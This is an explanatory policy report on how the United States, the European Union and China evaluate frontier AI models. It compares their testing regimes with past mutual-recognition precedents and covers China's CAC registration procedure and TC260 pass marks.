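# Coordinating frontier AI evaluation between the United States, the European Union and China

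## What it means for evaluation regimes to work together

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Governments have begun to evaluate them, which means running structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The United States, the European Union and China each do this differently and for different reasons. People in all three places may buy access to the same model or download it, so its developer may face three authorities that ask different questions about it.

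No agreement obliges the United States, the European Union or China to accept the others' findings about an AI model, and the handling of Chinese models in 2026 illustrates the problem. On 16 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI, a US government office, finished testing it on 8 July. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December and hacking skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The results on safeguards and security were mixed. By October European agencies were testing Chinese models too. The EU's Joint Research Centre was running open-weight ones on its own secure servers to compare their abilities, limits and risks with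 those of American and European models, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that draws on Politico. Inside China, a company that wants to offer the public a chatbot built on such a model must first register it and complete a security assessment, much of which concerns forbidden content.

When evaluation regimes don't coordinate, both developers and authorities are worse off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that developers will not want to arrange access differently for each regime, provide the same information repeatedly or wait through rounds of testing that yield the same evidence. Each authority must also find its own skilled testers, and may not learn of a danger that another has discovered.

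### The three regimes in brief

In the United States, the task belongs to an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The office was called the AI Safety Institute (AISI) until June 2025, then CAISI, the name on the GLM-5.2 assessment, and is now CAISSI. Developers give it access to their unreleased or closed models under voluntary agreements. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the office's main concerns as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI in general. The office also examines what the page calls adversary systems, including whether they may contain backdoors.

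The European Union regulates general-purpose AI (GPAI) models through a binding law, the EU AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of these models. The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, a status the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The main risks of concern are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk, according to Arab48's news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي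 يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which adds that the Commission has sent requests for information to Chinese companies too.

China's lead regulator for public generative AI services is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Its rules are also binding and apply before a service opens to the public. The assessment deals mostly with content, especially material the authorities regard as a threat to state power or social stability, but also with discrimination and infringement of personal rights. A model could do well on every American test of whether it helps users with weapons and still fail in China because of its answers about history, or the reverse.

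### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation starts from a claim to test, such as "this model can find and exploit flaws in ordinary business software". Testers call the ability in question the construct. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises defining it before testing begins, because the result will support claims about that ability and no wider ones. The guidance is for outside testers and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States and the EU but not China.

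Testers then use a set of tasks as a proxy for the claim. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions or open-ended problems that a person or another AI model marks against a scheme. If the tasks are too easy, every strong model gets nearly full marks and the test can no longer distinguish between them. If the questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model may score higher than it would on unseen ones, so testers often keep questions or answers private.

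An evaluation result applies to a particular version of a model, which the model's name alone does not identify. Two companies hosting the same model may run it at different numerical precision or set different limits on how much text it can process, which can materially change its abilities. Testers who host a model themselves particularly risk degrading its performance through software bugs or wrong settings. An American and a European laboratory could therefore download the same Chinese model, give it the same questions and get different scores for reasons unrelated to either laboratory's judgement. Under the network's guidance, testers should record the model version, the host, the test code, all settings and whether the safeguards were on.

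How much a tester can learn also depends on access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends in text and reads the output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the tester train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives full access to the model's internal workings. With deeper access, testers are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. They also learn more if they have information about the model's training and enough time. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet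 4.5 had about a week. During a long test, however, the developer may change the model and release a different version from the one tested.

Evaluators do not need special access to examine the internals of an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. That is why the Joint Research Centre could test Chinese models without negotiating access with their developers. Downloading a model still does not give the Centre the developer's training records or internal test results.

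Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. They can rewrite prompts, let the model reason for longer, or give it more attempts, and the effect can be very large. If a model solves a certain kind of task in one attempt out of five, a tester who allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 20%. A tester who allows ten, and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, should expect 1 − (1 − 0.2)^10, or about 89%, provided that the attempts are independent. Both figures are correct. Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers tune their prompts on the same questions they later report. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final run only.

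Last, somebody has to decide what the score means by setting a threshold, the result at which an authority or a developer treats a risk as too high or a safeguard as too weak. The network's guidance leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope, probably deliberately. How much danger to accept is a political question, and governments can agree on how many attempts to allow without settling it.

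### Degrees of coordination

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, has studied how regulators in many fields cooperate across borders. The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* describes a continuum of arrangements, from exchanging information to harmonising rules. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, describes the trade-off: sharing information requires little of countries but may not do much to reduce friction for companies, while common rules can reduce it significantly but become harder to agree on with each country that joins. For the evaluation of AI models, it is enough to distinguish seven degrees of cooperation.

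| Degree | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | One authority warns another that a model helped testers to plan a cyberattack. | Protection of secrets, if the finding is confidential |
| Shared methods | Two authorities follow the same guidance on scoring and record-keeping. | Comparable methods |
| Joint testing | Two institutes run one set of tasks on one model and compare scores. | Comparable methods, protection of secrets, and some trust in the partner's work |
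| Reuse of evidence | A European official reads an American test report and makes a separate judgement from it. | Comparable methods, trust in the tester, protection of secrets, and legal room to consider foreign evidence |
| Equivalence | One authority decides that another's rules reach the same result as its own. | Trust in the foreign system, methods that give comparable assurance, and legal power to make the finding |
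| Mutual recognition | Two authorities accept each other's tests and do not repeat them. | All four conditions, on both sides |
| Common rules | Two jurisdictions adopt one threshold and one test procedure. | All four conditions, and new law on both sides |

The order is rough. Equivalence can be quicker to reach than joint testing, for example, because a single government can declare it alone.

Equivalence is one authority's finding, often unilateral, that another's rules achieve the same result as its own. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which covers product rules, requires members to give positive consideration to accepting each other's regulations as equivalent, even where the regulations differ.

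Mutual recognition is an agreement by which each authority accepts assessments made under the other's supervision, without repeating them. The OECD explains that most such agreements cover conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets its requirements, and do not change either side's requirements. Applied to AI, an American laboratory would test a model against European requirements and the AI Office would accept the result, even if the two governments disagreed about what is dangerous. Recognition of the rules themselves, which makes a product lawful in one country because it is lawful in the other, is rare outside the EU and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand.

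Interoperability is the looser condition in which authorities in one regime can read and use evidence produced for another. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) uses the word more broadly, for any intentional overlap and consistency between rules, such as two countries writing the same technical standard into their laws. The narrower sense is more useful for evaluation because it can be tested by checking, for example, whether a European official can work with an American test report.

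One proposal for making evaluation regimes work together uses the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer would build the case from modules and activate the ones each jurisdiction requires. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sets out this idea and describes three obstacles. Jurisdictions require different standards of proof, legal duties are hard to turn into technical claims that an auditor can check, and the testing behind the evidence follows no common standard, which makes it hard to reproduce.

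### Four conditions

How closely two authorities can work together depends on comparable methods, trust in the tester, legal power to rely on a foreign result, and protection of secrets.

Methods can be comparable without being identical. The WTO agreement asks members to accept foreign results whenever possible, even when the procedures differ, so long as they give equivalent assurance. For AI models, identical procedures might mislead, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore wants scoring to be the same for every model but allows prompts and settings to vary with the purpose of the test. Its guidance builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a US draft that CAISI released for comment in January 2026, so the United States and the EU already have some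 common ground. That common ground is narrow, because the guidance covers only automated tests, mainly of capability. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise could not, and both bear directly on the weapons risks that concern the two governments most.

Trust in a tester begins with its competence, which the WTO agreement says should be "adequate and enduring" and which a laboratory can show through accreditation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on their governance arrangements, including whether their accreditation bodies have signed an international recognition arrangement. A signature is weak evidence of competence in testing frontier AI, because it shows that other countries accept the accreditation body's work in general. The country may still have no laboratory able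 to test a frontier model.

Trust in an evaluator also depends on more than its competence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) argues that independent evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and funds. They must also have the means to run and repeat tests, and to keep doing so for years. Governments have a further reason for doubt, which is each other's motives. The American office that tests Chinese models also has instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A regulator in Beijing or Brussels may reasonably wonder how impartial its findings are, and Washington will have the same worry about a test supervised by the CAC.

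The OECD found that mutual recognition agreements work only where the rules differ little and the partners have high confidence in each other's administration. Cooperation also tends to be easier between a large economy and a small one, where it is obvious who makes the rules, and harder on politically sensitive subjects, though the OECD says both tendencies vary by sector. Both would make cooperation harder for the United States, the EU and China, because all three are large economies and frontier AI is politically sensitive. Recognition does not require complete trust, however, since the WTO agreement lets every member make reasonable spot checks.

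An official who finds a foreign test convincing may still lack the legal authority to accept it in place of a domestic one. In the EU, the AI Office can demand documents from a provider and run its own evaluation if they are insufficient, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. A provider could presumably include a foreign test report among those documents, which would be reuse of evidence, but binding the office to accept the report would take something more. In the United States, no federal law requires a frontier model to pass a test before release, so there is no requirement that a European or Chinese result could satisfy, and a recognition agreement would not relieve companies of any obligation there. The WTO agreement does not fill the gap, because it covers goods but not services, and most people use frontier models as an online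 service.

Developers have the most obvious secrets to protect. A tester with grey-box access can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it returns, and with deeper access might recover some of its parameters. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage this risk by keeping the parameters on their own servers, limiting and logging what testers do, or having them work on site. Their proposals concern testers the developer has agreed to admit. A developer will be more reluctant to agree if the findings may reach a foreign government, and its own government may forbid it.

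Testers also need to keep some information secret. Their questions become less useful once they leak into training data, and some of their records describe how to build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. This secrecy conflicts with the demand for comparable methods, because a foreign authority can hardly confirm that a test is as good as its own without seeing the questions. But the more authorities see them, the more likely they are to end up in a future model's training data.

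## How governments came to accept each other's product tests, 1998 to 2022

Governments have signed mutual recognition agreements since the 1990s, mainly to spare exporters from paying for the same test twice. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, counted more than 130 of these agreements, which most often cover telecoms equipment, electronics and the manufacture of medicines. Researchers know little about how well they work, because governments rarely report on their use. The best-documented agreement is the one the United States and the European Community, now the EU, signed in London in May 1998.

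### How a mutual recognition agreement works

Suppose an American company wants to sell a telephone in Germany. European law sets the requirements, and in the 1990s a European body had to certify that the phone met them. Under the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998), an American laboratory can do that job. It still tests against European requirements. The procedure runs as follows:

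1. An American authority designates a laboratory. For telecoms, the authority is NIST or the Federal Communications Commission, and it must check that the laboratory meets the European criteria for testing bodies. The usual evidence is accreditation, in which a specialist body inspects the laboratory's staff, equipment and procedures against international standards.
2. The United States proposes the laboratory to the European side, which has 60 days to confirm it or object. To contest the laboratory's competence, the Europeans need documented evidence.
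3. During a trial period, which lasts two years for telecoms, each side evaluates test reports from the other's laboratories and builds up confidence in them.
4. After the trial, European regulators accept the laboratory's results "without any further conformity assessment of the products", and the phone can enter the market.

European laboratories test against American rules in the same way.

The importing side keeps considerable control. Its regulators can pull a dangerous product from the market, provided they inform the other side within 15 days. If one side doubts a listed laboratory, a committee for the sector has ten days to resolve the dispute, and a joint committee then has another ten. If both fail, the doubting side can have the laboratory suspended. Each side has one vote in the joint committee, which decides unanimously, so neither can force the other to keep recognizing a laboratory.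 The agreement also does not extend recognition to third countries, so if the United States accepts tests from Japan, the EU does not have to.

### Accreditation networks and WTO rules

Accreditors also need to be checked, so they assess one another through two international networks. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) is for accreditors of laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) is for accreditors of bodies that certify products and management systems. In each network, members that pass sign an arrangement to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. China's national accreditor, CNAS, signed both arrangements, as did American and European accreditors. Correia de Brito and colleagues also list private agreements under which Mexican certifiers accept safety tests of electrical goods from Chinese laboratories.

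Political rivalry does not prevent the recognition of tests on ordinary goods. But the networks' arrangements are voluntary and create no duties for governments, so a European regulator can treat CNAS accreditation as a sign of competence and still insist on a European test.

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade binds member governments, including China's. Members must base their technical rules on international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. The agreement only encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition. They also have a duty to accept equivalent foreign test results, but it is limited in practice because the importing country makes the first judgement of what counts as equivalent.

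The agreement's security provisions weaken it further. Article 2.2 lets governments restrict trade through technical rules for legitimate aims, including national security. Article 10.8 adds that no member has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The words "they consider" leave most of that judgement to the government concerned. A state that treated its AI test results as security information could probably withhold them even if the agreement applied to online services.

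### The 1998 agreement, sector by sector

The negotiators attached six annexes to the agreement, one for each sector, and their fates differed widely.

| Sector | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | In operation since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | In operation since December 2000 |
| Recreational craft | In operation from June 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | Never in operation |
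| Medical devices | Never in operation, defunct since 2003 |
| Medicine factories | Stalled until 2017, then extended to every EU member state by 2019 |

Agreement was easier in telecoms because it was becoming a global market with international standards. The same was largely true of electromagnetic compatibility, which concerns whether a device disturbs other equipment or is disturbed by it. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 testing bodies for telecoms and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility, and NIST still acts as the American authority for both sectors. But this success was limited, because the EU relaxed its telecoms rules in 1998 and let manufacturers declare their own equipment compliant, which left American exporters with less need for a recognised laboratory. Correia de Brito and colleagues find it ironic that recognition is generally most feasible in lightly regulated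 markets, where companies need it least.

A change in the rules can end recognition, as happened with recreational craft. The annex on recreational craft covered only safety, so when the EU added limits on noise and emissions, the annex no longer matched European law and went out of use. Its loss probably affected few exporters, because American boatbuilders had preferred to keep their existing arrangements with European certifiers.

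The electrical safety annex failed because most of its benefits would have gone to Europeans. American exporters already had easy access to Europe, where manufacturers could declare most electrical goods safe themselves. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required tests by laboratories it had recognised. The two sides then quarrelled over how to approve European laboratories. European authorities submitted applications from laboratories in 15 countries, largely in languages other than English, and OSHA rejected several as incomplete. OSHA also insisted on visiting the laboratories, although under the annex it was supposed to rely on European authorities for on-site reviews.

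The European Commission later asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations instead. After a public consultation that began in October 2008, OSHA (2010) analysed the request and refused it. Its head called the existing system "reliable and cost-effective", according to Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU’s electrical safety system*. In December 2022 the two sides agreed only to "continue exploring" cooperation on conformity assessment, as the industry association Orgalim (2023) noted when it called for a new agreement on machinery and electrical equipment.

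The annex on medical devices ran into a similar obstacle at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In Europe, makers of low-risk devices could declare their own compliance, while the FDA certified such devices itself and did not want to give up control. The two sides also classified some risks differently. They extended the trial period by two years but never completed the confidence-building work, and they let the annex lapse.

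The annex on medicines covered the public inspectorates that check whether factories follow good manufacturing practice. The FDA had to decide whether each European inspectorate was equivalent to its own. The *EC-U.S. MRA Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)* set a fairly modest test. Procedures could differ as long as the systems were comparable enough for inspection reports to be informative. The FDA nonetheless wanted to study each country's laws and practices, asked for joint training and inspections, and complained that it had too little money for the work. The three-year trial ended without a finding. Canada assessed the same 15 systems in less time, which suggests that the task was feasible and that the FDA lacked the will or the resources.

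The FDA's position changed as more medicines came from factories in Asia. The agency had limited staff, and its inspectors were visiting European plants that European inspectors had already checked. In 2012 Congress gave it explicit power to rely on foreign inspections, and from 2014 its officials watched European inspectorates audit one another. The two sides amended the annex in 2017. The FDA recognised eight national inspectorates that November and the last of the EU's 28 in July 2019, more than 21 years after the two sides signed the original agreement. Each side kept the right to inspect a factory itself.

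The annexes that worked in the early 2000s covered only about a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had in view, although the European Commission has since cited estimates that recognition raises exports by 15 to 40%. As early as 2004, Commission staff concluded in a paper that new agreements were not worth pursuing unless the two sides first aligned their rules, and that a political agreement cannot guarantee implementation when an independent agency is responsible for it. The US and the EU reached an agreement on marine equipment fairly easily that year because both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization. It covers 49 types of equipment.

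### Common Criteria and the limits of software testing

The closest precedent for testing AI models is Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory examines the product, a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, and the other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept the certificate. The United States, Germany, France, Japan and India are among the members that issue certificates. Other members only accept them, as Cyprus has done since August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

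The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL 1 to EAL 7, which measure how thoroughly evaluators have examined a product. At EAL 2 they work from a specification and an outline of the design, run tests and try fairly simple attacks. At EAL 4 they also examine some of the source code, and at EAL 7 the developer must supply formal, mathematical descriptions of the design. A product certified at a higher level is not necessarily more secure.

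The arrangement of May 2000 recognised certificates up to EAL 4. Its 2014 replacement lowered the general limit to EAL 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. The new arrangement also covers certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, which is a shared set of security requirements for one type of product. An international group of experts writes each profile and the matching tests. In its *Vision Statement*, the Common Criteria Management Committee wanted results that were "comparable, reproducible and cost-effective", and it therefore tied recognition to the level that all members could achieve.

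That reasoning excludes the higher levels. Deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluators' skill and judgement, which makes it harder for another country to know that its own laboratory would have agreed. A developer may also have to disclose its source code and design documents. A smaller group of European countries, including Spain, Finland and Norway, goes further under a separate agreement, SOG-IS (2010). They recognise certificates up to EAL 4, and higher ones for a few kinds of product, such as smart cards, where they have worked closely together on methods.

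Under the earlier Common Criteria arrangement, a member could refuse to recognise even an ordinary certificate if it wanted to use the product to protect classified information.

China has adopted the Common Criteria almost word for word as a national standard and certifies products itself, but it does not belong to the arrangement. The reason is probably political. New members need the consent of all existing ones, and the certification bodies often stand close to the intelligence services. The National Security Agency runs the American scheme, and researchers have linked a leading Chinese certification body to the Ministry of State Security. Each government would have to trust the other's agency, which may have an interest in finding weaknesses and not reporting them. Two countries can therefore share a technical standard and still not accept each other's certificates.

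### Aviation after the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators had come to trust each other far more. Under a 2008 agreement that took effect in May 2011, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relied heavily on each other's certification of new aircraft. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2022 that the two agencies' standards and procedures were largely similar, partly because of the agreement. As confidence grew, EASA became less involved in reviewing aircraft that the FAA had approved.

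One of those aircraft was the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators traced the crashes to software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and critics blamed the FAA for lax oversight. Other authorities had relied on the FAA's approval, so its mistake affected countries well beyond the United States.

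EASA broke with convention by grounding the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did (BloombergQuint, *Europe Says 737 Max Won’t Fly Until Its Design Review Complete*). It then set four conditions for letting the aircraft fly again: EASA would not delegate the decision, it would carry out its own broader design review, the causes of the crashes had to be sufficiently understood, and crews had to be adequately trained (City A.M., *Boeing 737 Max*). The review covered all the critical systems, not just the faulty software, which annoyed Boeing and some American officials (Claims Journal, 2021). The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021 after its own flight tests and simulator sessions (AIN, *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service*, 2021).

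Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, told the European Parliament that the agency had "stopped this trend" of shrinking involvement and would review more American projects independently. But Europe stayed in the agreement. EASA and the FAA went on harmonising their procedures, and in an interview with Hepher and Plucinska a later EASA director, Florian Guillermet, described them as "trustful partners" again. EASA had reduced its reliance on the FAA gradually and could restore it gradually. It could reduce that reliance only because it still had engineers and test pilots able to do the work. An authority that gives up its own testing to save money loses this option, and may not notice until its partner has made a serious mistake.

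### How frontier AI compares

The arrangements that lasted had fairly stable rules, testers whose competence outsiders could check, and few secrets to protect. Frontier AI compares poorly on all three, though some of these problems look less permanent than others.

Tests for frontier AI are less stable than those for telecoms equipment. The two-year trial period for telecoms would outlast several generations of frontier models, and few sets of AI test questions stay meaningful for ten years, as a limit on electromagnetic emissions does. Authorities could recognise a tester's methods and leave the particular tasks open, so that they would not have to renegotiate an agreement whenever a benchmark stopped being useful. Accreditation already works partly in this way, because an accreditor can judge whether a laboratory is competent to develop and validate new tests.

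The medicines annex is a better guide to handling testers than the telecoms annex, because government offices do much of the frontier testing and there is no large body of accredited private laboratories that a state could designate. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows foreign testing bodies under an agreement, but for high-risk AI systems and not for GPAI models. American and European officials could still do what the FDA eventually did and watch each other at work. That would cost little and need not commit either side to accepting any result. It would be much harder with China. The precedents for inspection between rivals come mostly from nuclear and arms control, where inspectors check compliance with a treaty and do not replace a national product test.

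Secrecy is the hardest problem to solve. The expert groups behind Common Criteria publish their tests and invite comments on changes. This does little harm, because a company that studies a published test for disk encryption and then passes it has usually built a product that encrypts properly. A pass gives no such assurance about an AI model that has trained on the published questions. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks resemble the high assurance levels and classified uses that Common Criteria members judge for themselves. A realistic agreement might follow the same compromise, with governments accepting each other's results on a limited set of routine tests and leaving the most dangerous subjects to each government.

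An agreement also has to offer something to both sides, and electrical safety is the most worrying precedent for this. OSHA had little reason to make that annex work, because American exporters could already sell in Europe based on their own declarations. The positions are reversed for frontier AI, where the Commission would be asked to give up control for the benefit of American exporters. Only the EU has binding duties, so recognition would spare American developers some work in Europe and give European developers almost nothing in return.

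## How China tests and registers AI models, 2023 to 2026

China also imposes binding duties, mainly through the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for people in mainland China. A company or laboratory that develops a model without offering it to the public is exempt, however capable the model is.

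### From application to release

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures do not define the phrase, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice it covers every AI service open to the public, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces. The requirement applies wherever the developer is based, and the CAC can have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks the rules. Apple chose to go through the process. It won approval for its AI features on iPhones in July 2026 and registered them for tablets and laptops in Shanghai in November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). It had trained a model specifically for China with help from Alibaba.

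A generative product usually needs two filings. One is for the algorithm and goes to the central CAC, while the other is for the generative service and goes to the CAC's provincial office, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain. The algorithm filing dates from 2022 rules on recommendation systems and is largely a formality. Officials test the model only for the second filing, which the Interim Measures barely describe. The best account of it comes from Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article based on interviews in 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. It usually runs as follows:

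1. The company files its algorithm online, with details of the business and the product and a security self-assessment on a CAC template.
2. It tests the model itself and submits five documents for the second filing: a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules its staff follow when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, and its test questions.
3. It opens test accounts so that officials can question the model before release. Some of the lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced this work to other agencies, but not which ones.
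4. If the officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. This can take several rounds.
5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the company can open the service. The CAC publishes basic facts such as the company's name, but no test results.

After release, the company must report changes to its filing within ten working days and repeat its self-assessment after any important update to the model. An application that only calls a model already on the register goes through a simpler procedure with the local authorities.

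The CAC has never published what its officials ask in step 3, although everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that forbidden content comes first. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices run the tests or just forward the documents to Beijing, and practice may differ by province. Pi and colleagues add that the rounds of consultation and testing have no explicit legal basis. That would complicate a recognition agreement, because a foreign authority would need to know which procedure it was accepting.

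Scholars also disagree about whether this is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many companies now merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, at least for chatbots and other products for the public. But no model formally fails, because a company whose model falls short can adjust it and try again indefinitely. The CAC lists only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

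The number of filings has grown quickly. Bit Wise counted 190 models by August 2024. By the end of 2025 the register held 748 generative services, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) gives the total at the end of October 2026 as 1,245, plus 955 applications built on registered models. The 748 and 1,245 figures count services, and one model may support several. The CAC was already struggling with the volume in 2024, when one lawyer said it was considering limiting the full procedure to high-risk models.

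Companies that skip the filing process risk fines and removal from app stores. A national campaign in 2025 targeted unfiled products, among other abuses, and by June platforms in Shanghai had removed more than 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

### The pass marks

The rules for the company's own tests come from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. The first version was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The GB/T prefix means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for the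 second filing.

Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health |
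| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

The provider writes its own question banks around these risks, draws random samples from them and compares the results with fixed pass marks.

| Test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
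| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Model's answers, checked by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
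| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The figures barely changed between the two versions. The 2024 document required separate software checks using keywords and using a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. The 2025 standard merged these checks, and it applies the data checks to each type of material, such as text or images, rather than to the training data as a whole. Its main text includes only one pass mark for the model's behaviour, 90% for its answers. The refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference".

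Suppose human reviewers find a listed risk in 70 of 1,000 sampled answers from a company's model, and software finds listed risks in 85 of 1,000. The model scores 93% and 91.5%, both above 90%. It refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%) and 12 of the 300 it should answer (4%), so it passes all four tests of its behaviour. A second company trains its model to be more cautious. Reviewers and software find risks in only 20 and 15 of its answers, so it scores 98% and 98.5%, and it refuses 297 of the 300 questions it should refuse (99%). But it also refuses 24 of the 300 it should answer (8%), and it fails because missing any one threshold makes the result non-compliant under the 2025 standard.

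That last test prevents a company from blocking every political topic. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 on each subject. A chatbot therefore has to discuss these subjects without saying anything forbidden about them.

The pass marks apply to the average across all risks, and no single risk has its own minimum score. A bank of 2,000 questions can include as few as 50 on terrorism, in which case a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. A model that gave a forbidden answer to all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points. In the refusal test, as few as 20 of the 500 questions can be about terrorism, or about 12 in a sample of 300. A model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96%, which is still a pass. A model could therefore fail completely on one serious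 risk and still comply with the standard if it did well enough on the others, although officials might notice the failure when they tested the model themselves.

The scores are also of little use for comparing one company's model with another's. Each company writes its own questions, which it should update at least once a month, so two companies that both report 93% may have used tests of very different difficulty. Neither document specifies how many attempts the model gets or which settings to use, details that testers should record under the international network's guidance.

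The 2024 document was more flexible when a company did not meet a provision. The company could report this, explain why another measure was just as safe or how it planned to comply, and conclude that it met the requirements "partially". It could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. An in-house report needed the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for the legal part of the assessment.

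### Content, data and severe risks

Most of the standard concerns a model's outputs and the sources of its training data. Before collecting data from a source, the provider must check a sample, and it cannot use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must also keep licences for open datasets, contracts for purchased ones and collection records for data it gathers itself. It needs consent for personal information. If it uses foreign data, it must combine them "reasonably" with Chinese data. An assessor checks samples of these records. The Chinese rules are stricter about the origin of data than most tests of frontier models, which examine the finished model.

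Some questions in the banks may well touch on weapons, since the list includes promotion of terrorism and harm to health. But the tests measure only whether the model gives a forbidden answer, not what it could do for a determined user who got past its refusals or whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. Measuring those abilities requires capability tests and elicitation like those the American office uses, and the standard includes neither.

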